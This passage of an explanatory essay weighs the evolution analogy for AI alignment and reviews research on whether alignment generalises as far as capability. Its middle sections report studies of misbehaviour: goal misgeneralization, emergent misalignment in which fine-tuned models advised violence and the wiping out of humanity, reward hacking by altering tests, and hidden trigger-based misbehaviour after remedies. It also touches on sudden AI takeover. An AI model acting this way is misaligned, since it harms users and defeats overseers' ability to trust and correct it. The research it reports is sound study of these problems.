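| Gene B | 5% fewer | 1.00 | 1.14 |

Gene A spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in about 188 generations, by which time the species is shrinking by almost 16% per generation. Gene B would make the species grow by 14% per generation if everybody had it, but it falls from 50% to 1% of the population in about 90 generations.

Something like gene A exists in nature. Sotala cites a textbook example from Futuyma and Kirkpatrick in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The shaded bushes die and the trees take over. But growing trunks takes energy that bushes put into fruit, and once every plant is a tree, they shade one another. The trees end up with fewer offspring on average than the bushes they replaced.

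This undermines Cannell's measure as a description of what natural selection favours within a species. A gene that every human carries has a frequency of 100% whether there are five million people or eight billion, so population growth does not raise its relative frequency. But relative frequency does not make humanity a failure either. Average relative fitness is always 1, so individuals and their genes can do better or worse than others, but the species as a whole cannot.

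Cannell said that humans succeed on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre's measure is reasonable, but it applies to individuals rather than to humanity as a whole. Most people could spread their genes far more than they try to. Byrnes remarks that if people cared about fitness for its own sake, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

### Selection between groups

Cannell answers that populations and species multiply too, not only genes. If a gene is too successful, its species dies out and the gene is lost, while species that keep such genes in check survive. Species also consist of many local populations, so a harmful gene may destroy one before it reaches the next. He cites the defences organisms have evolved against virus-like genes as a sign of selection at these higher levels.

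Such selection happens but is usually slow. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, or 40,000 generations at 25 years each, whereas gene A takes over in fewer than 200 generations. Local groups die out more often than species do, but migrants can carry a gene out of a dying group. TekhneMakre accepts that some selection occurs between species but thinks the vast majority of the work of designing humans took place within one lineage. If so, treating humanity's growth as the goal means picking an extreme result of a search and saying afterwards that the search was for that result.

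Philosophers of biology also disagree about how to describe these levels. Bourrat's *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* argues that selection between groups is a by-product of selection between individuals, and that the different levels are one process described from different perspectives. If this is right, Cannell cannot appeal to a second process with its own goal.

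Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell says that individual failures are irrelevant, because in many species only a few members reproduce and selection could not work if they all did equally well. The anthropologist Donald Symons gives this some support in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), where he warns that fitness is not the number of offspring an individual happens to have. One person's childlessness therefore does not prove that human drives have stopped working. But TekhneMakre's complaint is about what people try to do, and a couple who decide against children have failed in a different way from a salmon that a bear catches while it is trying to spawn.

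Cannell mainly compares genetic evolution to the whole technology industry, and humanity to a population of AIs. Some AIs may have bad goals, but he thinks a large population will be better aligned on average than its worst members. He accepts that the comparison doesn't hold if the first AI past some threshold suddenly takes over the world. He likens that to one medieval person gaining control of everything by magic, and gives only a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still serve human genes reasonably well. His optimism therefore depends partly on there being no sudden jump by a single system, which is one form a sharp left turn could take.

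### Fitness as a measurement

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that natural selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. He therefore rejects the assumption, which Soares and Cannell seem to share, that selection targets fitness itself. *Concepts of fitness and selection* reaches a similar conclusion under four different definitions of fitness.

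Sotala imagines breeding 100 moths for a pale colour. All 36 pale moths breed, along with three-quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, the pale version of the colour gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Each version's fitness is the ratio of new copies to old, which is 45 for pale and 32.5 for dark. These numbers measure how much the breeding favoured pale moths, but it would be strange to say that the breeder was aiming for fitness, since the breeder wanted pale moths.

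In the wild, the trait that selection favours keeps changing. Soot from English factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths became common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths returned. Sotala concludes that we should expect people to pursue the things selection favoured in their ancestors, such as sex, company and caring for children, and that they still do.

Sotala also doubts that contraception broke an old link between sex and children. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, often by killing or abandoning newborns. Anthropologists recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended this way. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, generally have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Sotala therefore thinks evolution gave people many desires and a way of weighing them that responds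 to circumstances. Hanson suggests that rich societies are returning to forager habits. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children.

This corrects one part of Soares's example, since the desire for sex was never the only thing that kept people reproducing. But the forager cases may not support Sotala's argument. A mother who cannot carry two infants may raise more surviving children by keeping only one, so her choice can serve her fitness. By contrast, a prosperous couple who stop at one child could usually raise several more.

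A commenter, leogao, accepts most of Sotala's facts but argues that the warning still holds, because the drives have stayed the same while their effects on reproduction have changed. Leogao also objects to the moth comparison. A breeder can choose any colour and breed moths of that colour, but in the wild dark moths spread because they survived better. Survival and reproduction explain both the shift to dark moths and the shift back, so it is reasonable to treat them as what selection was "for".

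In reply, Sotala accepts a weak argument, that motives can have different results in new conditions whatever the process that produced them was selecting for. He rejects the stronger argument that human history shows an AI's behaviour will by default become unrecognisable. He thinks an AI trained consistently for one thing might even keep to it better than people have, which explains his alternative title, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. That depends on whether developers can specify and reward one thing consistently. If raters sometimes reward flattery and sometimes honesty, the AI will learn from a mixture too.

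### Existence instead of genes

In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace responds to the familiar accusation that people in rich countries should be raising families of fifty, not spending their money on pampered dogs and sitting rooms. She replies that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas, tools and even rocks at the bottom of mountains. People may not spread their genes especially well, but they could settle other galaxies and last an extremely long time. She finds it remarkable that crude urges from 200,000 BC could lead to that.

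One critic calls this group selection under another name. Nothing in the mathematics of selection rewards total existence, and selection will favour individuals whose share of their group rises, even if they drive the group to extinction. Grace acknowledges that she may not be using "natural selection" in its dictionary sense, so this objection is mainly about terminology.

A more serious problem is that survival helps people achieve almost any goal, so humanity's long survival would be weak evidence that its goals had stayed true to anything. One commenter observes that alignment would be much easier if developers only needed AIs to want something that AIs would pursue anyway. But developers need AIs to care about people, which doesn't help AIs achieve most other goals.

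### The story of Ev

Pope thinks the human example is the wrong kind of case, and his argument about motives is separate from the one about learning lost at death. If genes correspond to a network's code and a lifetime to its training, a person born 50,000 years ago and a person born today are like two networks built from the same code but trained on different data. The difference in their behaviour therefore does not show that one trained system changed when it entered a new environment. A child who tries ice cream, enjoys it and asks for more has learned to want it from a reward.

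This is a good objection if the AI stops learning when its developers release it. It is weaker for an AI that keeps learning from its own work, because that AI would train on experiences its developers had not chosen. Byrnes wrote a story for this second case, in which a deliberate designer takes the place of natural selection.

In the story, a demigod called Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted each of them to do about as well for their own genes as they could, given how everyone else behaved. She gave them innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food, and brains that learn throughout life. She tested groups of them in the Africa of that time, adjusted the design until it worked, and then left them alone until 2025.

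When she returns, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the details of a tattoo. Some take drugs to change the hunger or attention she gave them. She had wanted them to explore their surroundings, but many explore imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house. People still have all the drives she gave them, but they have built things that satisfy those drives more directly than anything in her test did. Byrnes thinks technology has so far done this less for social feelings such as love and friendship, though he worries that AI companions will change that.

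Other animals had surprised Ev too, usually because the climate cooled or a new species arrived. An animal that digs holes might slowly change the soil it lives in, but humans changed their own circumstances much faster and more thoroughly than any other animal.

The story keeps the part of the analogy that does not depend on how natural selection works. Ev chose the drives and the learning method deliberately, as AI developers do, and she tested them. But her test could not include the inventions her own creations would later make. An AI that discovers new technologies would likewise face choices its developers had never thought of when they decided what to reward.

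Byrnes declines to say whether Ev should be pleased. If people replaced DNA with an artificial molecule that resists cancer, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about any molecule that does the same job or only about DNA itself. Either goal would have led her to build the same humans 100,000 years ago. Because Ev is fictional, readers can choose which goal she has.

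Real developers have goals of their own, so they can be disappointed. Unlike Ev, who did not check in for 100,000 years, they can also supervise an AI as it works, examine its internal workings and retrain it. Byrnes calls this an important difference, but he doubts that tests before release will be enough, because knowing many people has not made him confident about what humanity will do next.

### Facts and definitions

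Much of the disagreement is about what to call evolution's goal. Judging the same people by gene copies, relative frequency or continued existence gives different results, and observing them further could not show which was the true goal. TekhneMakre came to accept this during the dialogue with Cannell and stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, since evolution does not plan or want anything. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for an agent that pursues one goal although the process that made it selected for another. Soares also agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but does not find this reassuring.

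In these terms, humans are clearly selection-misaligned. Cannell's counterexamples, such as men who break the law to father as many children as possible through sperm donation, are exceptions. Selecting hard for something therefore need not produce a mind that wants it, but we can't tell from one species how often that happens or how much harm results.

Other disagreements are factual. Demographers will find out whether birth rates recover, and biologists can measure how much selection occurs between groups. Neither finding would change the forecast for AI much, because developers do not select AIs for their share of a gene pool. It matters more whether an AI's learned motives still produce the intended behaviour when its own discoveries give it new options. Developers can begin to test that on systems too weak to do much damage.

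## Has alignment lagged behind capability in AI systems?

Soares and Yudkowsky claim that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. Beren Millidge (2024) claims the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He had been reading a paper on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of making chatbots helpful and polite. In RLHF, people compare the chatbot's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper conjectured in passing that reward models usually generalise better than the chatbots they train. Millidge suspects that judging is generally easier than doing, and that alignment depends mostly on judging.

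### Judging and doing

Developers put little effort into reward models, which are often just a small network, or even a single layer of weights, on top of the much larger network that generates text. Reward models still work well, which Millidge takes as evidence that judging text is easier than generating it. Language models also learn what people value from ordinary text, because people like to discuss their values. He thinks the models' ethical judgements are not obviously worse than human ones.

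He sees the same gap in proofs, which generally take much less computation to check than to find, and in small children, who know what they want, and can tell when they aren't getting it, long before they are good at getting it. An AI that doesn't know whether an outcome would be good can also be cautious, assume the outcome is bad and avoid it. But assuming that every design will collapse doesn't help an AI that doesn't know how to build a bridge.

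If Millidge is right, people can give an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes doubts the conclusion, but he illustrates the argument by saying that he is firmly against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one.

The argument is stronger for outcomes than for plans. Nearly everyone knows they don't want a medicine that destroys the liver, but it may take years of trials to find out whether a particular molecule does so. If an AI proposed plans too complicated for people to follow, its judge would have to be able to predict their consequences. Millidge can answer that a reward model takes the larger network's internal states as input, so it benefits from whatever that network has learned.

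He points out another weakness himself. A chatbot trained hard against a reward model may find answers that the reward model wrongly likes. Suppose one possible answer in 10,000 is terrible but gets the top score. A chatbot that writes $n$ drafts and sends the highest-scoring one then sends a terrible answer with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

If a reward model misjudges one draft in 10,000, the chance that a chatbot produces at least one misjudged draft is 0.01% for a single draft, about 1% for 100 independent drafts and 63% for 10,000. The reward model is equally accurate in each case, but a chatbot that tries more drafts finds more of its mistakes. Alignment could therefore fall behind as capability grows, even if judging is easy. Developers reduce the problem by limiting how far training can move the chatbot from its earlier behaviour.

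Millidge's thesis also leaves open how an AI comes to act on its judgements, which is what worries Soares. Millidge thinks it is trivial to give a goal to an AI that predicts the results of its plans and picks the best one, but he admits he does not fully understand how to instil values in an AI that acts partly from habits reinforced by rewards.

### Do alignment techniques survive new capabilities?

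Pope bases his optimism on existing techniques. He lists eight ways of aligning language models and eleven capability advances that were recent in 2023. The alignment techniques include RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites texts according to written principles and then trains on the results. The advances include a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, and arithmetic that needs less memory. Pope expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs of technique and advance.

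He does expect some problems. If developers switch to a design that looks things up in a database as it writes, they may have to retune RLHF, and the model's behaviour will be harder to analyse. He thinks ordinary engineering can solve such problems, especially since the people behind the advances weren't even trying to keep alignment techniques working. His main exception is any technique that depends on a network's internal structure, because a new design may need new tools. DeepMind's plan for getting safely through a sharp left turn relies on such techniques.

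Pope's claim is a prediction that he did not test. He suggests that researchers test it by picking an alignment technique and a capability advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Even if no advance did, this would be limited evidence about the much larger change that worries Soares, because most of the eleven advances are more efficient or better ways to train the same kind of model.

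Pope is more concerned about AIs that refine their own training data, because he thinks models get their values mainly from data. He still considers the risk manageable, arguing that training a model to do X in situation Y mostly makes it do things like X in situations like Y. He is less sure what happens after several rounds of training each model on the previous model's output.

Byrnes thinks much of this optimism assumes close human supervision. People now read what a chatbot produces and decide what to do next. If they and the AI discover something that creates new options, they can tell the AI what they think of them. Byrnes does not object to AI used this way, but he expects somebody to build AIs that can generate, select and accumulate ideas on their own. An AI chief executive, for example, would have to keep working things out in areas that nobody could predict.

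An optimist might reply that the AI's good motives will persist without supervision, and that it will use its inventiveness to refactor code or choose a site for a solar-cell factory rather than to find strange new ways of satisfying its own drives, as people have done with video games. Byrnes considers removing supervision neither safe by default nor doomed, and would want to know how developers trained the AI before forming a strong opinion.

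A commenter on his review points out that developers tell an AI far more about what they want than the fictional designer Ev told humans. Developers train language models on court judgments, philosophy books and millions of personal stories with other people's reactions to them, whereas Ev gave humans a few crude drives. Another commenter argues that goals based on concepts should carry over to new situations better than goals based on sensations, such as a sweet taste. Both points support Millidge and Pope's case much more if training makes an AI pursue those concepts than if it only makes the AI understand them.

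### What would count as evidence?

Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will improve suddenly in many fields and that it will then stop behaving well. Pope expects steadier gains and thinks present techniques will mostly keep working. Millidge's thesis is only about alignment, so a sudden jump in capability would not refute it.

Everyone in this debate expects some AIs to misbehave, so a list of incidents cannot settle it. How far each failure spreads matters more. If alignment is a shallow layer over a capable system, damage in one place should cause bad behaviour in many unrelated domains. If alignment generalises well, failures should mostly stay close to whatever caused them, and developers should be able to repair them with a little more training. Whether failures get worse as models become more capable also matters.

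### Have capabilities jumped?

The clearest evidence for steady gains comes from *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss $L$ falls smoothly with the computation $C$ used to train it:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C \propto \frac{1}{L^{20}}$$

Reducing the loss by 10% therefore takes about eight times as much computation, and halving it takes about a million times as much. One of Byrnes's commenters cites a similar estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord and concludes that hardware alone will improve AI only slowly. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, alignment techniques that work on one will probably work on the next. The commenter adds that better algorithms, particularly ones that AIs discover themselves, could invalidate this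 argument.

However, a smooth fall in loss can accompany a sudden gain in a particular ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller language models did little better than chance while larger ones did far better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps resulted from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, passes with probability $p^{10}$:

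| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole number right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The skill improves gradually, but the test score rises suddenly. This explains the jump, but the jump still matters because an accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit. The same could be true of dangerous abilities that require many correct steps in a row.

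METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure something closer to practical usefulness in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models released since 2019. They then fitted a curve of this form for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, with some signs of a faster pace from 2024. At seven months per doubling, the time horizon would grow from 15 minutes to an hour in 14 months.

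That is very fast progress, but it shows no sudden jump. METR's researchers warned that their tasks are tidier than most real work. The method also becomes unreliable for the strongest models. Once a model can do nearly every task in the set, its time horizon is longer than most of the tasks that people have timed, so a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a great deal.

Byrnes would not find such trends reassuring, because they describe models that people improve with more layers, more data or better training methods. He uses "sharp left turn" for the point when AIs begin to improve through open-ended learning of their own, as humans did. We can't infer from a smooth trend before that point how fast AIs will improve afterwards.

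### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers had produced small-scale examples of capability generalising without alignment by the time Soares's essay appeared. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and ran to the far right, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

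Another of their games rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, keys were scarcer than chests, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they could never use.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported related results later that year. They rewarded one agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained it alongside an expert that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and collected penalties.

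These results support Soares's premise that training leaves the goal undetermined, since "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level. Moving the coin in only 2% of the CoinRun training levels made the failure much less common. But developers have to know what to vary, and they can't vary a circumstance that nobody has thought of. The experiments also changed the agents' surroundings without making the agents more capable, so they do not show whether the gap grows with capability.

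### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising result in language models. They took models that developers had already aligned and *fine-tuned* them, training them a little further on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior *emergent misalignment*.

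Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that was presented as educational, so the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves to cause it. One explanation is that the model learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, since an assistant that secretly gives people faulty code probably has bad ones. Other researchers emphasise properties of the training process, and the question remains open.

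Researchers have since produced the effect with very different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) mentions fine-tuning on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Even harmless material, such as a stated fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can produce the effect.

Emergent misalignment can also begin with *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task its developers intended. A coding model might alter the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. Domingues and colleagues note that Monte MacDiarmid and others found broad misalignment after reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training that companies use for their own products. Anthropic published MacDiarmid's study in November 2025. The finding matters because companies do not normally fine-tune their products on deliberately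 bad advice, but they do train them with rewards that a model might learn to cheat.

Emergent misalignment counts against Pope's rule that training a model to do X in situation Y mostly affects similar actions in similar situations. It also fits the idea that alignment is shallow, since a small amount of narrow training can damage it widely. But Millidge could use the same result to argue that good training might spread just as widely. If training on bad code makes a model give worse life advice, the model must connect different kinds of bad behaviour, and it might connect different kinds of good behaviour too.

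### How far does it spread?

In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reported that the damage fades with distance from the training data. They measured distance inside the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity forms a long list of numbers, or vector. Let $a$ be the vector for a test prompt and $c$ the average vector for the fine-tuning prompts. The distance between them is

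$$d = 1-\frac{a\cdot c}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They then gave each model 822 prompts that could all be answered harmfully, and had another AI rate the answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

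This means Pope's rule still largely holds, as long as "similar" means similar to the model and not to a human reader. Medical and financial advice cover different subjects, but both are answers to someone who wants help. The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its meaning, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

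The correlation makes the relationship look a little stronger than it is. The researchers grouped prompts into batches of up to 20 before comparing them, which removes much of the random variation, and they reported results from the layer of each network that gave the best result. A correlation of about −0.7 also leaves roughly half of the variation between batches unexplained.

Work by Li and colleagues also weakens a popular theory that all emergent misalignment has one internal cause. Anna Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice changed internally in similar directions. They had also suppressed bad behaviour in one model using a direction taken from another. If this worked for all emergent misalignment, developers might be able to fix many failures with one repair. Li and colleagues confirmed that the directions for bad medical and financial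 advice were similar, with an average score of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical. The score for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, which means the two directions were unrelated. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

Other findings suggest that the effect is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage*, from July 2026, describes models that seemed to recover almost at once after training on a few good examples, but it traces most of this recovery to a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, researchers could repeatedly switch the models between good and bad behaviour, so neither the alignment nor the misalignment was deep.

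### Are newer models harder to corrupt?

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested the resulting 104 models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to advice on weapons of mass destruction. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice isn't showing emergent misalignment when it gives more of it. For almost every harmful dataset, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed.

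To compare behaviours that start at different levels, they divided each increase by the largest increase possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of a model's answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceived in 60% of answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, $\Delta$ would be 0.5, because it had moved half of the way to 100%. The results, averaged over the datasets, were:

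| Model | Average $\Delta$ for all behaviours | $\Delta$ for deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
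| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily it was corrupted, although the largest models should have done worst if alignment became more fragile as models grew. The two most recently released models were the hardest to corrupt, and each did much better than the older models from the same family. This is some evidence that alignment can keep up with capability.

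It isn't strong evidence, though. The trend with release date does not hold across all eight models. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method changed only part of most of its layers, so the method may have had less effect on it. Gemma-4-31B looks safe on average but became considerably more deceptive. The researchers also fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

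Ministral's poor result is also hard to interpret. The model lost nearly seven points on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence rather than misalignment.

The study also shows that developers could easily miss such changes. Most researchers measure emergent misalignment by asking the eight general questions that Betley's group introduced and scoring the share of misaligned answers. This score is a fair guide to the total amount of misalignment but doesn't reliably show what kind it is. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero in this study, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of altered models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

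Attempts to fix misalignment can make it harder to detect. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and others, who found that some common remedies produce models that pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains a certain trigger. This resembles the false sense of security that Soares predicted, although the researchers had introduced the misalignment themselves.

### Would Soares count any of this?

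A sharp left turn requires a leap in capability, and none of these experiments includes one. The game-playing agents kept the abilities they already had. Fine-tuning on bad data made all eight models in the large comparison less coherent on average, and their capability hardly rose. The experiments show that alignment can fail while capability stays level or falls. This supports the premise that training does not determine an AI's goal, but it does not show whether a large gain in capability would break alignment that had been working.

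Soares wouldn't give the encouraging results much weight either, because he expects alignment scores to improve before the turn. He never specified the capability thresholds that might change his mind, but he describes a task far beyond present systems. In Yudkowsky's "strawberry problem", an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells would show that the AI is very capable. Making strawberries instead of something else would show that people can direct it, and stopping afterwards would show that it accepts limits or shares a subtle human idea of leaving things alone.

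Researchers can look for a sharp left turn before any AI is able to duplicate a strawberry at the cellular level. They could apply Pope's proposed test to successive models, using the same alignment technique on each and checking whether it works less well after a large gain in capability. They could also let a model learn from its own work for weeks and then check whether it still accepts correction. A failure in either test would be much closer to what Soares describes than any result from the fine-tuning experiments. Repeated success would count against his prediction, especially if the models had mastered subjects that their training did not cover, although he could still argue that they had not reached the decisive threshold.

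## Can AI systems build up knowledge among themselves?

On the cultural account, human capabilities grew rapidly once groups began to gain knowledge faster than they lost it. AI systems might do the same if they could retain one another's discoveries, select the good ones and build on them, which are roughly the abilities Byrnes thinks open-ended progress requires. So far, people have done much of this for them by choosing training data, checking results and deciding which models to keep. On this account, one could test whether AI systems can do it alone by removing the people and seeing whether a population of systems still gains knowledge from one generation to the next.

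### Four channels

Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, finds that a program crashes whenever a file name contains a space. The discovery is at first only in the agent's *context window*, the text a model can take in at once. It can reach other AI systems through four channels, and each loses something different:

| Channel | What it passes on | What it loses |
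|---|---|---|
| A shared context window | Everything in the current session | All of it when the session ends, and older parts sooner if the session is long |
| Stored notes and shared code | Whatever an agent writes down | Doubts, failed attempts and skills that the agent did not record |
| Training on another model's output | Skills and habits that affect the output | Rare cases, and knowledge that never affects the output |
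| Copied weights | Everything the original learned in training | Whatever the original worked out after training |

Human teaching is slower than any of these, and nobody can copy a surgeon's skill directly into another person's brain. But a teacher can notice a pupil's misunderstanding and choose an exercise to correct it, and the pupil may remember the lesson for decades. A stored note can't respond to its reader, and two agents in conversation can question each other only until the session ends.

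Shared code is a good way to retain skills because an agent can run a program without understanding it. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent based on GPT-4. Voyager wrote a short program for each new task, such as making a pickaxe. GPT-4 checked whether each program had worked, and Voyager saved the successful ones in a library to reuse. Voyager kept acquiring skills even though GPT-4's weights never changed. When the researchers removed the library, its progress tended to level off.

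### Models that learn from models

Training on another model's output can work very well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a model with 32 billion weights. One version practised by reinforcement learning, and the other trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's much larger model R1. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reinforcement learning version solved 47% and the version trained on examples solved 72.6%, which was still below R1's own score of about 80%. DeepSeek had filtered the examples to remove wrong or unreadable solutions.

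Without such filtering, quality can decline from one generation to the next. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this *model collapse*. The decline was much milder when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

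Rare knowledge disappears first. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model writes 10,000 documents that reproduce the frequencies in its training data as well as chance allows. The probability that none of the first model's documents mentions the disease is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

If so, the next model never learns about it. If the disease survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has vanished after ten generations is about 84%. Small human groups can lose a skill in the same way when the few people who have it die.

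The decline depends on each generation's data replacing the last. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead trained each model on the original data plus everything that earlier models had written. For a simple statistical model whose first generation has error $e$, they showed that the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = n\,e \qquad\text{or}\qquad E_{\text{keep}} \le e\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,e$$

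After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large if each dataset replaces the last, but less than 1.65 times as large if the old data remain. Keeping the old data prevents collapse, but the models can improve only if something also selects better examples.

Models can also pass on traits that nobody intended. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no visible reference to owls. After a second model was trained on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same weights.

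### Generations of learning agents

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether successive agents with short lifetimes could do better than one agent with a long lifetime. They set a strict standard, requiring the last of $G$ generations, each with $T$ steps of experience, to outperform a single agent with $G \times T$ steps.

The agents did three kinds of task. In one, they worked out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, they moved around a grid of 49 squares, seeing only the nine squares in front of them, and had to reach coloured goals in an unknown order. In the third, they looked for a short route through cities whose positions were at least partly hidden.

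Each new agent worked alongside the best agent of the previous generation. It could watch that agent but could not read its memory or weights, and it received no reward for copying it. The chance of seeing that agent fell steadily from 100% on the first attempt to zero on the last, so the new agent had to learn to do the task without it.

In one version of the experiment, the agents kept fixed weights and accumulated knowledge in their working memory. They beat the single-lifetime agents on all three tasks, and routes through the cities grew shorter over the generations. In the other version, each agent trained its weights from scratch. On the digit task, one generation of accumulation beat an agent that had trained alone for the length of five generations.

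Part of this advantage had little to do with culture. An agent that trains for a long time tends to get stuck in its early habits, and Cook and colleagues found that resetting part of its network also helped. However, combining resets with learning from predecessors worked better than either alone.

In the version with fixed weights, agents first learned to watch others by training alongside an expert that knew the answer but sometimes made mistakes. When the expert made too many mistakes, the agents did not learn to use what they saw, and when it made too few, they came to rely on it and explored less. In the toy model of cultural growth, agents that relied too heavily on the expert would have a high $r$, because they retain what others know, but a $g$ close to zero, because they add almost nothing.

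These agents therefore retained and improved what earlier ones had learned, but a rule in the program selected whom they learned from. The tasks also had fixed best answers, and with weight training, agents on the route task improved little after two generations. As with the homing pigeons, the results show that improvements can accumulate, but not that they would do so indefinitely.

### Chains of language models

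Language models can pass on ideas, but repeating a text does not improve it. In 2024 Jérémy Perez and colleagues had language models play a game of telephone, in which each model rewrote the text it received and passed it on. Nothing in the game favoured better texts, so the texts drifted towards typical levels of properties such as positivity and difficulty. They drifted more when the instructions gave the models more freedom.

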